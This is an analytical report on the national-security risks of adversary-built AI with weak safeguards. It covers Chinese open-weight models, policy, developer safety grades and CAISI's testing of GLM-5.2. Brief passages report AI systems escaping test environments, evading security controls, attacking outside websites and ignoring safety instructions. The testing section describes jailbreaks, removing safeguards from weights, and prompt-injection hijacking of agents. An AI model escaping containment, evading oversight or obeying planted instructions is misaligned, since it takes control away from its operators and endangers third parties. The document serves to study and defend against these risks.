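# Foreign Adversaries' AI Without Adequate Safeguards as a National Security Threat to the United States

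## What the concern is and the terms it uses

A rival state's artificial intelligence (AI) can endanger Americans even if that state intends no attack. The systems in question are general-purpose AI models, which learn from very large collections of text, code and images and can then write software, work through scientific problems or operate other programs for a user. People in the field call the most capable models at a given date "frontier models". A safeguard is any measure that prevents a model from being misused, causing accidents or acting outside its operator's authority. The concern is about capable models that have too few safeguards and are controlled by governments hostile to the United States or by companies under their jurisdiction.

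The argument about safeguards does not depend on a foreign developer or government intending harm. A company in Beijing could publish a model for ordinary commercial reasons, and a criminal in a third country could use it to attack an American hospital a week later. Hostile governments also use AI deliberately for espionage and war, and missing safeguards may make that easier.

### Four routes to harm

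The most evidence exists for misuse by outsiders, in which a developer releases a model with weak or easily removed protections and someone else uses it to do harm. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, cite researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike, who said in October 2026 that hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organizations in 14 countries. This finding does not establish that DeepSeek or Beijing wanted the attacks. Such models are also hard to trace after release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, points out that a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

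A system can also cause harm that nobody asked for. This concern mostly applies to agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with software tools. In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, published a definition of a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes it as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or the human oversight its operator imposed. The system is the source of the incident rather than the target, as it would be in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies' examples include unauthorized payments and unauthorized movements of physical machinery. Their definition excludes agent hijacking, in which an agent obeys commands that an attacker has planted in material it reads, so that case belongs with misuse. In the most severe incidents, called loss of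 control, the operators cannot readily stop what the system is doing. Ding and Anderson report a mild incident in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a testing environment belonging to the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute but did not try to attack other companies' websites.

Another hazard is that a rival's military might field an AI system that picks the wrong target or acts faster than an officer can check, and Americans could then die in a clash that neither government chose. Gabbard (2026), testifying to the Senate in March as director of national intelligence, said that AI had already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts. Her testimony establishes that militaries use AI in such decisions, but not that any rival's system is unreliable, which is harder to determine from outside.

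The remaining route to harm is through American developers, who may shorten their own tests because they fear that a rival will not wait. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* illustrates this reasoning by quoting David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who holds that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts". In this case an American system does the harm, and the foreign state contributes only the pressure to move quickly. A policy of responding to foreign AI by moving faster at home can therefore make this kind of harm more likely.

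### Which governments, and why mostly China

"Foreign adversary" is a legal term, and the Secretary of Commerce decides whom it covers. The federal regulation *Determination of foreign adversaries* (eCFR, current to 7 August 2026) names China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro, listed as "Maduro Regime". The test is a "long-term pattern or serious instances" of conduct significantly adverse to US national security or to the safety of Americans. The list has legal effect only for Commerce's rules on information and communications technology, and the Secretary can change it without prior notice, effective immediately.

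The Justice Department keeps a separate list for its rules on sensitive personal data. The sixth entry in eCFR's *Determination of countries of concern* is Venezuela itself, whereas the Commerce list names Maduro. The Commerce entry now seems somewhat dated, since Gabbard told the Senate that Maduro was under arrest and that Venezuela's leadership had begun to cooperate with Washington.

Nearly all the evidence on AI safeguards concerns China, because China is the listed state whose companies build models close to the frontier. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, calls it the most capable competitor in the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), and names no other rival in the chapter on AI. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models, so outsiders can examine them, and a great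 many people use them. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach models from many companies: in August 2026, seven of its ten most-used models were Chinese and free to download. (OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who shop around among models, so the share in the wider economy is probably lower.)

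Russia, Iran and North Korea appear in the record mainly as attackers. ODNI estimates that North Korea nets at least $1 billion a year from cryptocurrency theft and other financial crime, and notes that a hacking group linked to Iran claimed in March 2026 to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company. These figures matter because hackers in all three countries can download the same Chinese models as anyone else, though neither figure is evidence about AI. The models these governments use are therefore probably a more pressing concern than the models they build.

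### The layers of safeguard

The amount of protection that remains after a model is released depends on the form of the release. A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Hall observes that "open source" is a common but loose name for such models, since their developers don't usually release the training data or the code.

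Some safeguards have to be in place before a model reaches customers, and the main one while a developer trains and tests an agent is containment. The voluntary October guidance described in the National Law Review recommends giving the agent the least access it needs, running it on single-use infrastructure, limiting it to approved network addresses reached through a monitored gateway, and keeping a way to shut it down quickly. The agencies tell developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

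Developers add the next layer of safeguards in training, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. These refusals are a model-level safeguard because they are part of the model itself. Users get around them with jailbreaks, which are inputs that draw out what the model should withhold. Refusals also leave the underlying ability in place, so some developers try to reduce the ability instead. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. A further question is how much of such an ability a determined user could train back in.

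The concern also includes the physical and digital security of model weights. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026) argues that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its frontier models, and that the thief could trivially train the safeguards away. If he is right, a foreign adversary could acquire AI without safeguards by stealing a closed American model.

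Deciding whether to release a model is also a safeguard. The American company Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and gave it to selected organizations for defensive work. Alibaba, which had built a large following by publishing its Qwen models, launched the latest flagship version without releasing the weights, as Ding and Anderson also report. If a model does go on sale, the developer can add system-level safeguards: filters on requests and answers, identity checks, and monitoring for suspicious use. Government testers or independent auditors can provide outside oversight at any of these stages.

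Publishing the weights affects these layers very unequally:

| Layer | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Filters, user checks, monitoring | Gone for anyone who runs a private copy, because they sat on the developer's servers |
| Security of the weights | Nothing left to protect |
| Release decision | Irreversible: the developer can take down the download page but not the copies |
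| Trained refusals | Still in the model, but a user can train them out |
| Containment in testing | Finished; whoever runs the model now has to supply their own |
| Outside oversight | Can warn users and influence the next model, but cannot recall this one |

The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. A criminal group could easily afford that, and so could a state. A careful company can build its own filters around an open model, but an attacker won't.

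The lack of restrictions that makes open models attractive to intruders can also help defenders. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI system broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hall writes that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions made them refuse to analyze some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

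Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of the danger to the "harness", software separate from the weights that connects a model to files and tools and lets it run code. Two people who download the same model can therefore face very different risks, depending on what they let it access.

### How the question entered American policy

In 2023, before the United States had a policy on Chinese models, the Biden administration set up a testing body, the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its duties include unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks and leading the evaluation of both American and adversary systems, according to the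 House Science Committee (2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is the body whose test environment failed to contain Kimi K3.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces the relevant passages with its researchers' comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The passages appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", so they recommend evaluating Chinese models, though people often describe the plan as an order to do so. One recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) study frontier models from China for alignment with Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish the results "as appropriate". Another recommends that CAISI work with the national security agencies to assess the security vulnerabilities and malign influence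 that could come from using adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, including backdoors (hidden means of access or control). The plan also recommends comparing capabilities and measuring how far foreign systems have spread.

The mandate emphasizes propaganda and planted flaws, which a hostile government might have put into a model. A model that is dangerous because its developer left out safeguards fits only under "security vulnerabilities". The plan also says that AI capabilities will spread and that, because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models probably foreshadow what adversaries will soon have.

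CAISI later tested several Chinese models, but its own position has since become less secure. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A month later it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), a version of the same Associated Press story, describes a recent request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Anyone who relies on its findings about Chinese models has reason to watch whether it remains independent.

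ODNI's annual assessment of March 2026, which gives the intelligence agencies' view, describes AI as a defining technology of the century and says China aims to displace the United States as the global leader in it by 2030. For military uses, it lists targeting, weapons design, cyber operations and greater autonomy for uncrewed vehicles. It warns that such applications need careful engineering against the risks of autonomy "before they are broadly deployed", and says it is essential that humans keep control of the machines and of how people use AI. The AI chapter does not tie these warnings to Chinese weapons in particular, and they would apply equally to American ones. Gabbard's testimony was slightly more pointed, referring to machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

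Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the assessment with those of 2024 and 2025. The new assessment gives AI far more prominence but drops the earlier attention to election interference and disinformation. According to the article, Gabbard described a "China-run" extortion operation that used an AI tool against governments and health services in August 2025. In her written statement, she blames only "cyber actors" and names neither their country nor the tool, so the case is weak evidence about China.

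### The main positions

People who consider the threat grave and growing tend to compare Chinese AI with Huawei, whose network equipment spread through rural America before Congress paid to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee draws that parallel and adds that, in cybersecurity, it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models trail by six months. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) traces the most significant risks to the party-state behind the systems, and describes exposure "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Mahmood, who writes for the America First Policy Institute, shares the alarm about theft, proliferation and large-scale malfunction but rejects "safetyism", his term for earlier approaches that would have overregulated AI. Estimates vary for the capability lag, the time a rival needs to match a leading model. Mahmood gives an average of three months for open-weight systems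 generally, while 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months for China's best models across dozens of tests.

Others accept the danger but doubt that a developer's nationality explains much of it. They can cite Ding and Anderson's account of the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their own models had evaded security controls and attacked third-party websites. Mint's *AI national security threat* discusses the Hugging Face attack alongside a Reuters account of tests in which a Z.ai model repeatedly ignored safety instructions. In the same article, Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, calls weak federal oversight of American AI companies a "national security threat." Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere, and questioned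 leaving the most powerful systems to a few firms.

On the third view, the threat is exaggerated and some people benefit from the exaggeration. The Chinese version appears in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026), a translation of the CNAS study with an introduction by the magazine *Wenhua Zongheng*. The magazine's editors argue that the "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the American state into suppressing China, whose cheap models are weakening American control over the world's digital infrastructure. In the American version, talk of a race with China gives developers and officials a reason to refuse domestic regulation they would have disliked anyway. Its adherents can cite the AI Action Plan, which opens with the race and whose first set of recommendations is to "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". 80,000 Hours partly agrees. It disputes that Chinese competition rules out slowing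 down, arguing that China could not keep up without American help, but it takes Chinese capabilities seriously and expects whatever is worrying in today's best American models to appear in Chinese models about six months later.

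## Judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate

To judge whether a developer protects its models properly, an assessor usually starts by reading what the developer has published. This takes little effort, and before a model's release there may be nothing else to examine. But an assessor can easily misjudge the developer this way, because a company can publish a good policy and ignore it, or take sensible precautions and never mention them.

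### A checklist

Seven questions cover most of what an assessor can learn from public documents.

1. Has the developer published a risk framework with thresholds? A framework is the company's own account of the dangers it tests for and what it will do about them. A threshold is the level of ability at which it promises stronger protection. "Could cause severe harm" is too vague to work as one, since the company can decide afterwards whether a model meets it.
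2. Did it test for dangerous capabilities before release? The tests should cover cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. The testers also have to try hard to draw the ability out, because a half-hearted test makes a model look weaker than it is.
3. Did it disclose the results, including the awkward ones, with enough of the method for someone else to repeat the test?
4. Did anyone outside the company test the model before release, and were they free to publish?
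5. Did the release decision follow from the tests? The best evidence is a case in which the company delayed, restricted or cancelled something because of a result. It also matters who can overrule the safety staff.
6. How does the developer protect the weights? With an open-weight model this matters only until publication.
7. Does it report incidents, and to whom?

The second and fifth questions should carry more weight for an open-weight developer, which cannot undo a mistake after releasing the weights. For each question, an assessor should distinguish between what outsiders have confirmed, what the company claims and what nobody outside the company knows. An answer of "no" should be recorded separately from these and also requires evidence.

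### How the developers compare

The broadest recent ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, says that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel therefore marks against a demanding standard, and its grades are more useful for comparing companies than as a verdict on any one of them. Four of the six domains bear directly on the checklist:

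| Developer | Risk framework | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- | C | C |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Moonshot, Tencent | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |

The two American companies are far ahead of the three Chinese ones, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have no published framework. The reviewers attribute Z.ai's and Alibaba's marks largely to Chinese regulation, and call deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". Nationality explains only part of the pattern, because the American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and both scored below Z.ai and Alibaba.

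At the 2024 Seoul summit, developers from several countries, including China's Z.ai, committed to publishing safety frameworks with risk thresholds. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments, and that compliance was patchy everywhere. DeepSeek was absent from the second round of a separate set of Chinese industry commitments. However, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab did publish a risk framework and test results, working with Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. The Chinese state evidently tolerates such publication, so the companies that have not published probably chose not to.

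The panel credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their operators. It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI runs a wider range of tests and uses outside testers. All three Chinese companies received an F, though the panel praises Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai for having some working arrangements for responding to incidents.

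Neither American company does well on the fifth question. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. The panel also wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group. Checking only whether a company has a framework would miss both problems.

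Assessors can easily mistake other security disclosures for reports of AI misuse. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious users it has cut off. Z.ai's public "Security Disclosure Ledger" lists flaws that the company's models found in other people's software, so it doesn't show how often people have misused GLM models.

The index leaves out Moonshot and Tencent, so the assessor has to work from their individual releases. Moonshot has published a partly unflattering test result, which counts towards the third question. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said publicly in November 2026 that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". His statement shows awareness at a senior level, but it does not replace a threshold.

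Concordia AI tracks Chinese developers more continuously than a twice-yearly index can. According to the publication list of its *AI Safety in China* (2026), it released the latest edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report on 14 July. Five days later, it released a second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, on which it evaluates models itself. Concordia AI also works with some of the organizations it tracks, and it wrote a report with Z.ai in September, so an assessor should read its work alongside sources with no such ties.

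### What Chinese law requires

China's binding AI rules apply mainly to services offered to the public in China. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Providers must also uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that threatens state power. The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require visible marks and hidden metadata on AI-generated material. Ethics rules from 2023 require a committee to review sensitive research, and a further panel of experts to review some AI systems.

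None of these rules sets a level of cyber or biological ability above which a company must not release a model. Chinese officials address such dangers mostly in guidance. The fullest example is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, drew up under the internet regulator's direction and released in September 2026. In the preface, the committee warns about automated cyberattacks and asks whether self-improving AI could advance beyond human control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles, although the committee elsewhere calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

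The new edition of the framework is more practical than the previous two. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, describes its five grades of risk and its appendix on agents. Each agent should have its own identity and the least access it needs, a human should approve high-risk operations, and the operator should withdraw an agent's credentials when retiring it. These measures are sound and close to what the American agencies recommended a few weeks later. But the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains in an interview published by 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that the framework is not binding, though regulators can use it as a standard when they supervise a company. That could matter a good deal in China, because a company that needs a regulator's approval has reason to follow the regulator's advice.

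Some of the guidance may become law. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a May 2026 policy in which three government bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by AI agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, expects to be the first in the world. The Chinese government has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic has advocated.

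Outside testing exists in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, invites companies to register for safety assessments. An assessor who finds a certificate should ask what the test covered and whether the company chose which model to submit.

### Political control and protection from harm

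The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for the security of the political system as well as for protection from accidents, which makes Chinese documents hard to score. According to OhmyNews, Framework 3.0 lists the catastrophic dangers that Americans discuss, but also threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare" and limits on cultural diversity. It counts foreign export controls that cut off China's supplies as a risk inherent in AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of this conception are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies", and that the Party's goals constrain what individual companies and scientists can do.

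Some tools of political censorship could also help prevent the misuse of AI. A government that requires companies to register before launch could add a cyber or biological test to that process. A company that can screen political material out of its training data can use similar methods to screen out attack code. Staff who monitor a public service for forbidden speech could also monitor it for people writing malware.

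The evidence so far suggests that these abilities do not carry over automatically. An issue of AI Safety in China from late 2025 summarizes tests in which a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. By then the content rules had been in force for two years. The same think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. Officials have since become more vocal. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

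Content filters on a Chinese chat service protect the Chinese state from that service's users, but they do not affect an attacker abroad who runs the model's weights privately. A U.S. assessor should therefore not count political filtering in itself as a safeguard, and should look for separate evidence about each kind of harm.

### The changes of late 2026

Between August and November 2026, Chinese developers and ministries did several things that earlier critics had said they would not do. Z.ai was first. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its security, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously justified such a delay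 publicly on safety grounds.

Z.ai had good reason to be careful. By its own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against Mythos 5's 78.0%. eWeek calls the model's cyber ability "emergent", while Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai trained it on cyber tasks. If Axios is right, Z.ai deliberately built a hazardous capability and then took two weeks to address the danger.

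The delay gave defenders a head start, and Z.ai warned affected organizations before it published the weights later that month. But two weeks is not long when the company's ledger lists 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Z.ai also kept the most sensitive attack functions for vetted partners and trained the model to reject malicious requests, but it acknowledged that neither measure restricts someone with a private copy. It published no threshold for canceling the release, so outsiders cannot tell what test result, if any, would have led it to do so.

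Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, Moonshot tried to reduce the model's cyber ability by removing dangerous cyber material from its training data. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports the company's figures. The filtering lowered the model's cyber ability by 9.5 percentage points, but it still scored 81 on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 33 for its predecessor. If the 9.5-point reduction was measured on that same benchmark, the filtering prevented only about a sixth of the gain the model would otherwise have made. Moonshot says this is because better coding data in general also improves hacking.

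The independent testing company Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro had the highest cyber scores of any open-weight model. The model refused none of the company's test questions on safety grounds, whereas Alibaba's Qwen refused some. The 9.5-point reduction, by contrast, is Moonshot's own number. Moonshot defends the release by arguing that defenders everywhere should have such tools, and that they should not be confined to a few closed systems. That argument has some force as a reason to release a dangerous model, but it does not make the model less dangerous.

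Tencent's reduction of cyber functions in Hy4 is harder to judge because Ding and Anderson give no measurement of it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive cyber material from training offers "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but cannot eliminate the risk. To confirm Tencent's claim, a tester would have to compare Hy4 with a version trained on the full data, which only Tencent could supply, or at least show that Hy4 does worse than similar models on attack tasks but equally well on ordinary programming.

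Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its flagship Qwen model probably does the most to limit misuse, because the company can keep its filters in place and close abusive accounts. It is also the easiest safeguard to verify, because anyone can check whether the weights are available, though this does not show how well Alibaba monitors its customers. The company's motive may be partly commercial, in which case it could release the weights when its business reasons change. Withholding the weights also makes the sixth question on the checklist relevant again, because unreleased weights are worth stealing.

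### The draft export ban and the promised standards

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's export control list. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* describes which would be banned from export and which would need a licence. The bans would cover AI with high success rates at generating and running malicious code, evading defenses, escaping test environments or copying itself. They would also cover models trained on the most sensitive state data, agents for military and other critical uses, and some deepfake detection. None of the proposed bans concerns biology. AI that finds and exploits software flaws would need only a licence, though in practice it could be hard to distinguish from a malicious-code tool.

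A general-purpose model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines. The first is training with at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as the largest Chinese models had used by October. The second is having at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Four Chinese models had reached that size, but ChinaTalk points out that a developer could avoid the test by building slightly smaller models. The third is ranking in the world's top ten on one of several measures. These include safety performance, so a model could in principle need a licence because it is unusually safe.

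The biggest limitation of China's proposed export controls is how they treat open release, the route most likely to put a model in an attacker's hands. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the Commerce Ministry said technology already public through open-source release would fall outside the controls. The ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source development, which let a company export once it has registered the export. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to rush models out before the rule becomes final. Because the controls apply only to exports, they would not stop a Chinese company from building an attack tool or a Chinese agency from using one.

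Safety is only one purpose of the controls. ChinaTalk argues that many of them mainly protect Chinese intellectual property. In KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Omdia analyst Lian Jye Su sees them as a response to Western demands for technological sovereignty. When the ministries published the draft, they allowed a month for comments, and the bans had no legal force. However, a requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately, which gives Beijing information it did not have before.

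The timing only partly supports Ding and Anderson's suggestion that the draft led to Tencent's and Moonshot's restraint. Z.ai's delay came two months before the draft, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro just twenty days after it, probably too soon to have filtered the data and trained a large model in response. Earlier private signals from officials, or the companies' own worry about what their models could do, may explain the sequence.

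The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, went further in early November, saying it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. An official spoke of building in security during development. This is still a promise, and its value will depend on whether the standards are compulsory, set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and apply to weights that a company publishes abroad. The standards committee has also begun drafting rules on how companies release and reuse open models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may sort these models into tiers by risk. Such rules would address the gap that the export draft leaves.

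### How documents mislead

A company can leave a promise unfulfilled for years without anyone having to announce it, as happened with the Seoul commitments, or remove it in a revision, as happened with the American pause pledges. An assessor should save a dated copy of each framework, compare it with the next version, and give little weight to any commitment the company has never had to act on.

When a company keeps its tests private, its public summary can be accurate and still mislead. Moonshot was reported to have "scaled down" its model's offensive ability, but that may be true only in comparison with a version nobody outside the company has seen, not with the model it replaced. A claimed reduction means little without a known baseline. For an American assessor, the most useful baseline is what attackers could already download the day before the model's release.

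A company that publishes nothing about its safeguards may still have some. The Future of Life Institute surveyed the companies it graded to fill gaps in the public record. Z.ai answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so the low grades of those two partly reflect how little they disclosed. Z.ai and Alibaba each earned a C- in the domain on current harms, which covers standard safety benchmarks and matters such as privacy and military use. Meta earned a D- and xAI an F, although both have published frameworks and the two Chinese companies have not. DeepSeek may also be doing more than it discloses. Colville reports that one of its researchers told a conference in November that the lab was exploring limits on some of its models' capabilities. On the checklist, DeepSeek gets a "no" for having a published framework and an "unknown" for internal testing.

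## Testing a foreign model once it is released

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can check its claims without the developer's permission, though the work takes expensive computers and several weeks. CAISI has published tests of Chinese models since September 2025, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of its procedure. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, the testers finished on 8 July, and CAISI published the findings on 17 July, so people who downloaded the model in the first month had no CAISI assessment to consult.

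### Setting up the test and measuring ability

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of sending questions to Z.ai's service. Z.ai therefore could not watch the test or adjust the model during it. The testers also had a private copy with no filters around it, as an attacker would. They used Z.ai's recommended settings, and they chose a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers.

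Before measuring anything new, the testers reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two exams, one in graduate-level science and one in competition mathematics. If testers set a model up badly, it will get low scores that don't reflect its ability, and the developer can then dismiss the whole report. CAISI found that even leaving out a short instruction from Z.ai about how to lay out answers lowered scores on the mathematics tests by 5 to 10%.

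The next step was to measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The most useful one for security is ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a copy of V8 with a known flaw and tries to build the most powerful exploit (a working attack on the flaw) it can. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

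CTF-Archive is a set of 285 hacking puzzles. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. Keeping a test private stops developers from training on the answers, deliberately or by accident.

The table gives some of the scores CAISI reports, in percent. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are Anthropic's models and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

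| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive, hardest set (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science exam) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
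| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

GLM-5.2 scores about the same as the American models on the exams but far below them on hacking and long programming tasks. Someone who looked only at the exam scores could easily conclude that the gap had closed.

The AI Action Plan recommended looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI, but the GLM-5.2 assessment does not test for them. It also does not test whether the model stays within its instructions when working as an agent.

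### Why the American filters go off and then on again

For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. The filters would have stopped the models from completing many hacking tasks, making them look weaker than they are. GLM-5.2 had no filters to switch off. Every model still had its trained refusals.

The safeguard and hijacking tests are meant to measure what an ordinary user or attacker can get from each model. In these tests, the American models ran with their filters on, as the public gets them. GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models ran without filters, as people who host them privately will usually run them. Z.ai could fairly object that its own online service might do better. CAISI did not test that service and acknowledges that its results could differ.

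The ability scores probably understate how attractive Chinese open-weight models are to attackers. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench with its filters off, and a criminal cannot simply buy that version. A weaker model that never refuses a request may be more useful to that criminal than a stronger one behind a filter.

### Refusals and hijacking

To test refusals, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks and made the malicious purpose of each explicit, because defenders ask for much of the same technical help as attackers. The testers sent each request without a jailbreak, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. They scored the answers for both compliance and relevant detail, because a jailbroken model sometimes agrees to help and then produces nothing useful.

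GLM-5.2 did well on this test. It refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But the testers also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without a stated bad intention, and it never refused in up to 300 turns. The safeguard seems to respond mainly to how a request is worded, and an attacker has no reason to say what the exploit is for.

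GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is weak evidence of how much the model would actually help someone trying to make a weapon.

All of these rates come from prompting alone. A person with the weights can also remove the refusals, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The ability score is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do, because he can get the model to do nearly everything it is able to do. The refusal rate is more informative about misuse by people who will not go to that trouble.

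The hijacking test concerns a different victim, the business that uses the model as an agent. CAISI built a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, planted hostile instructions in them, and counted how often the agent carried out the attacker's task. It tried 31 public attacks and used a separate round of trials to pick the best one for each situation, as a careful attacker would. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

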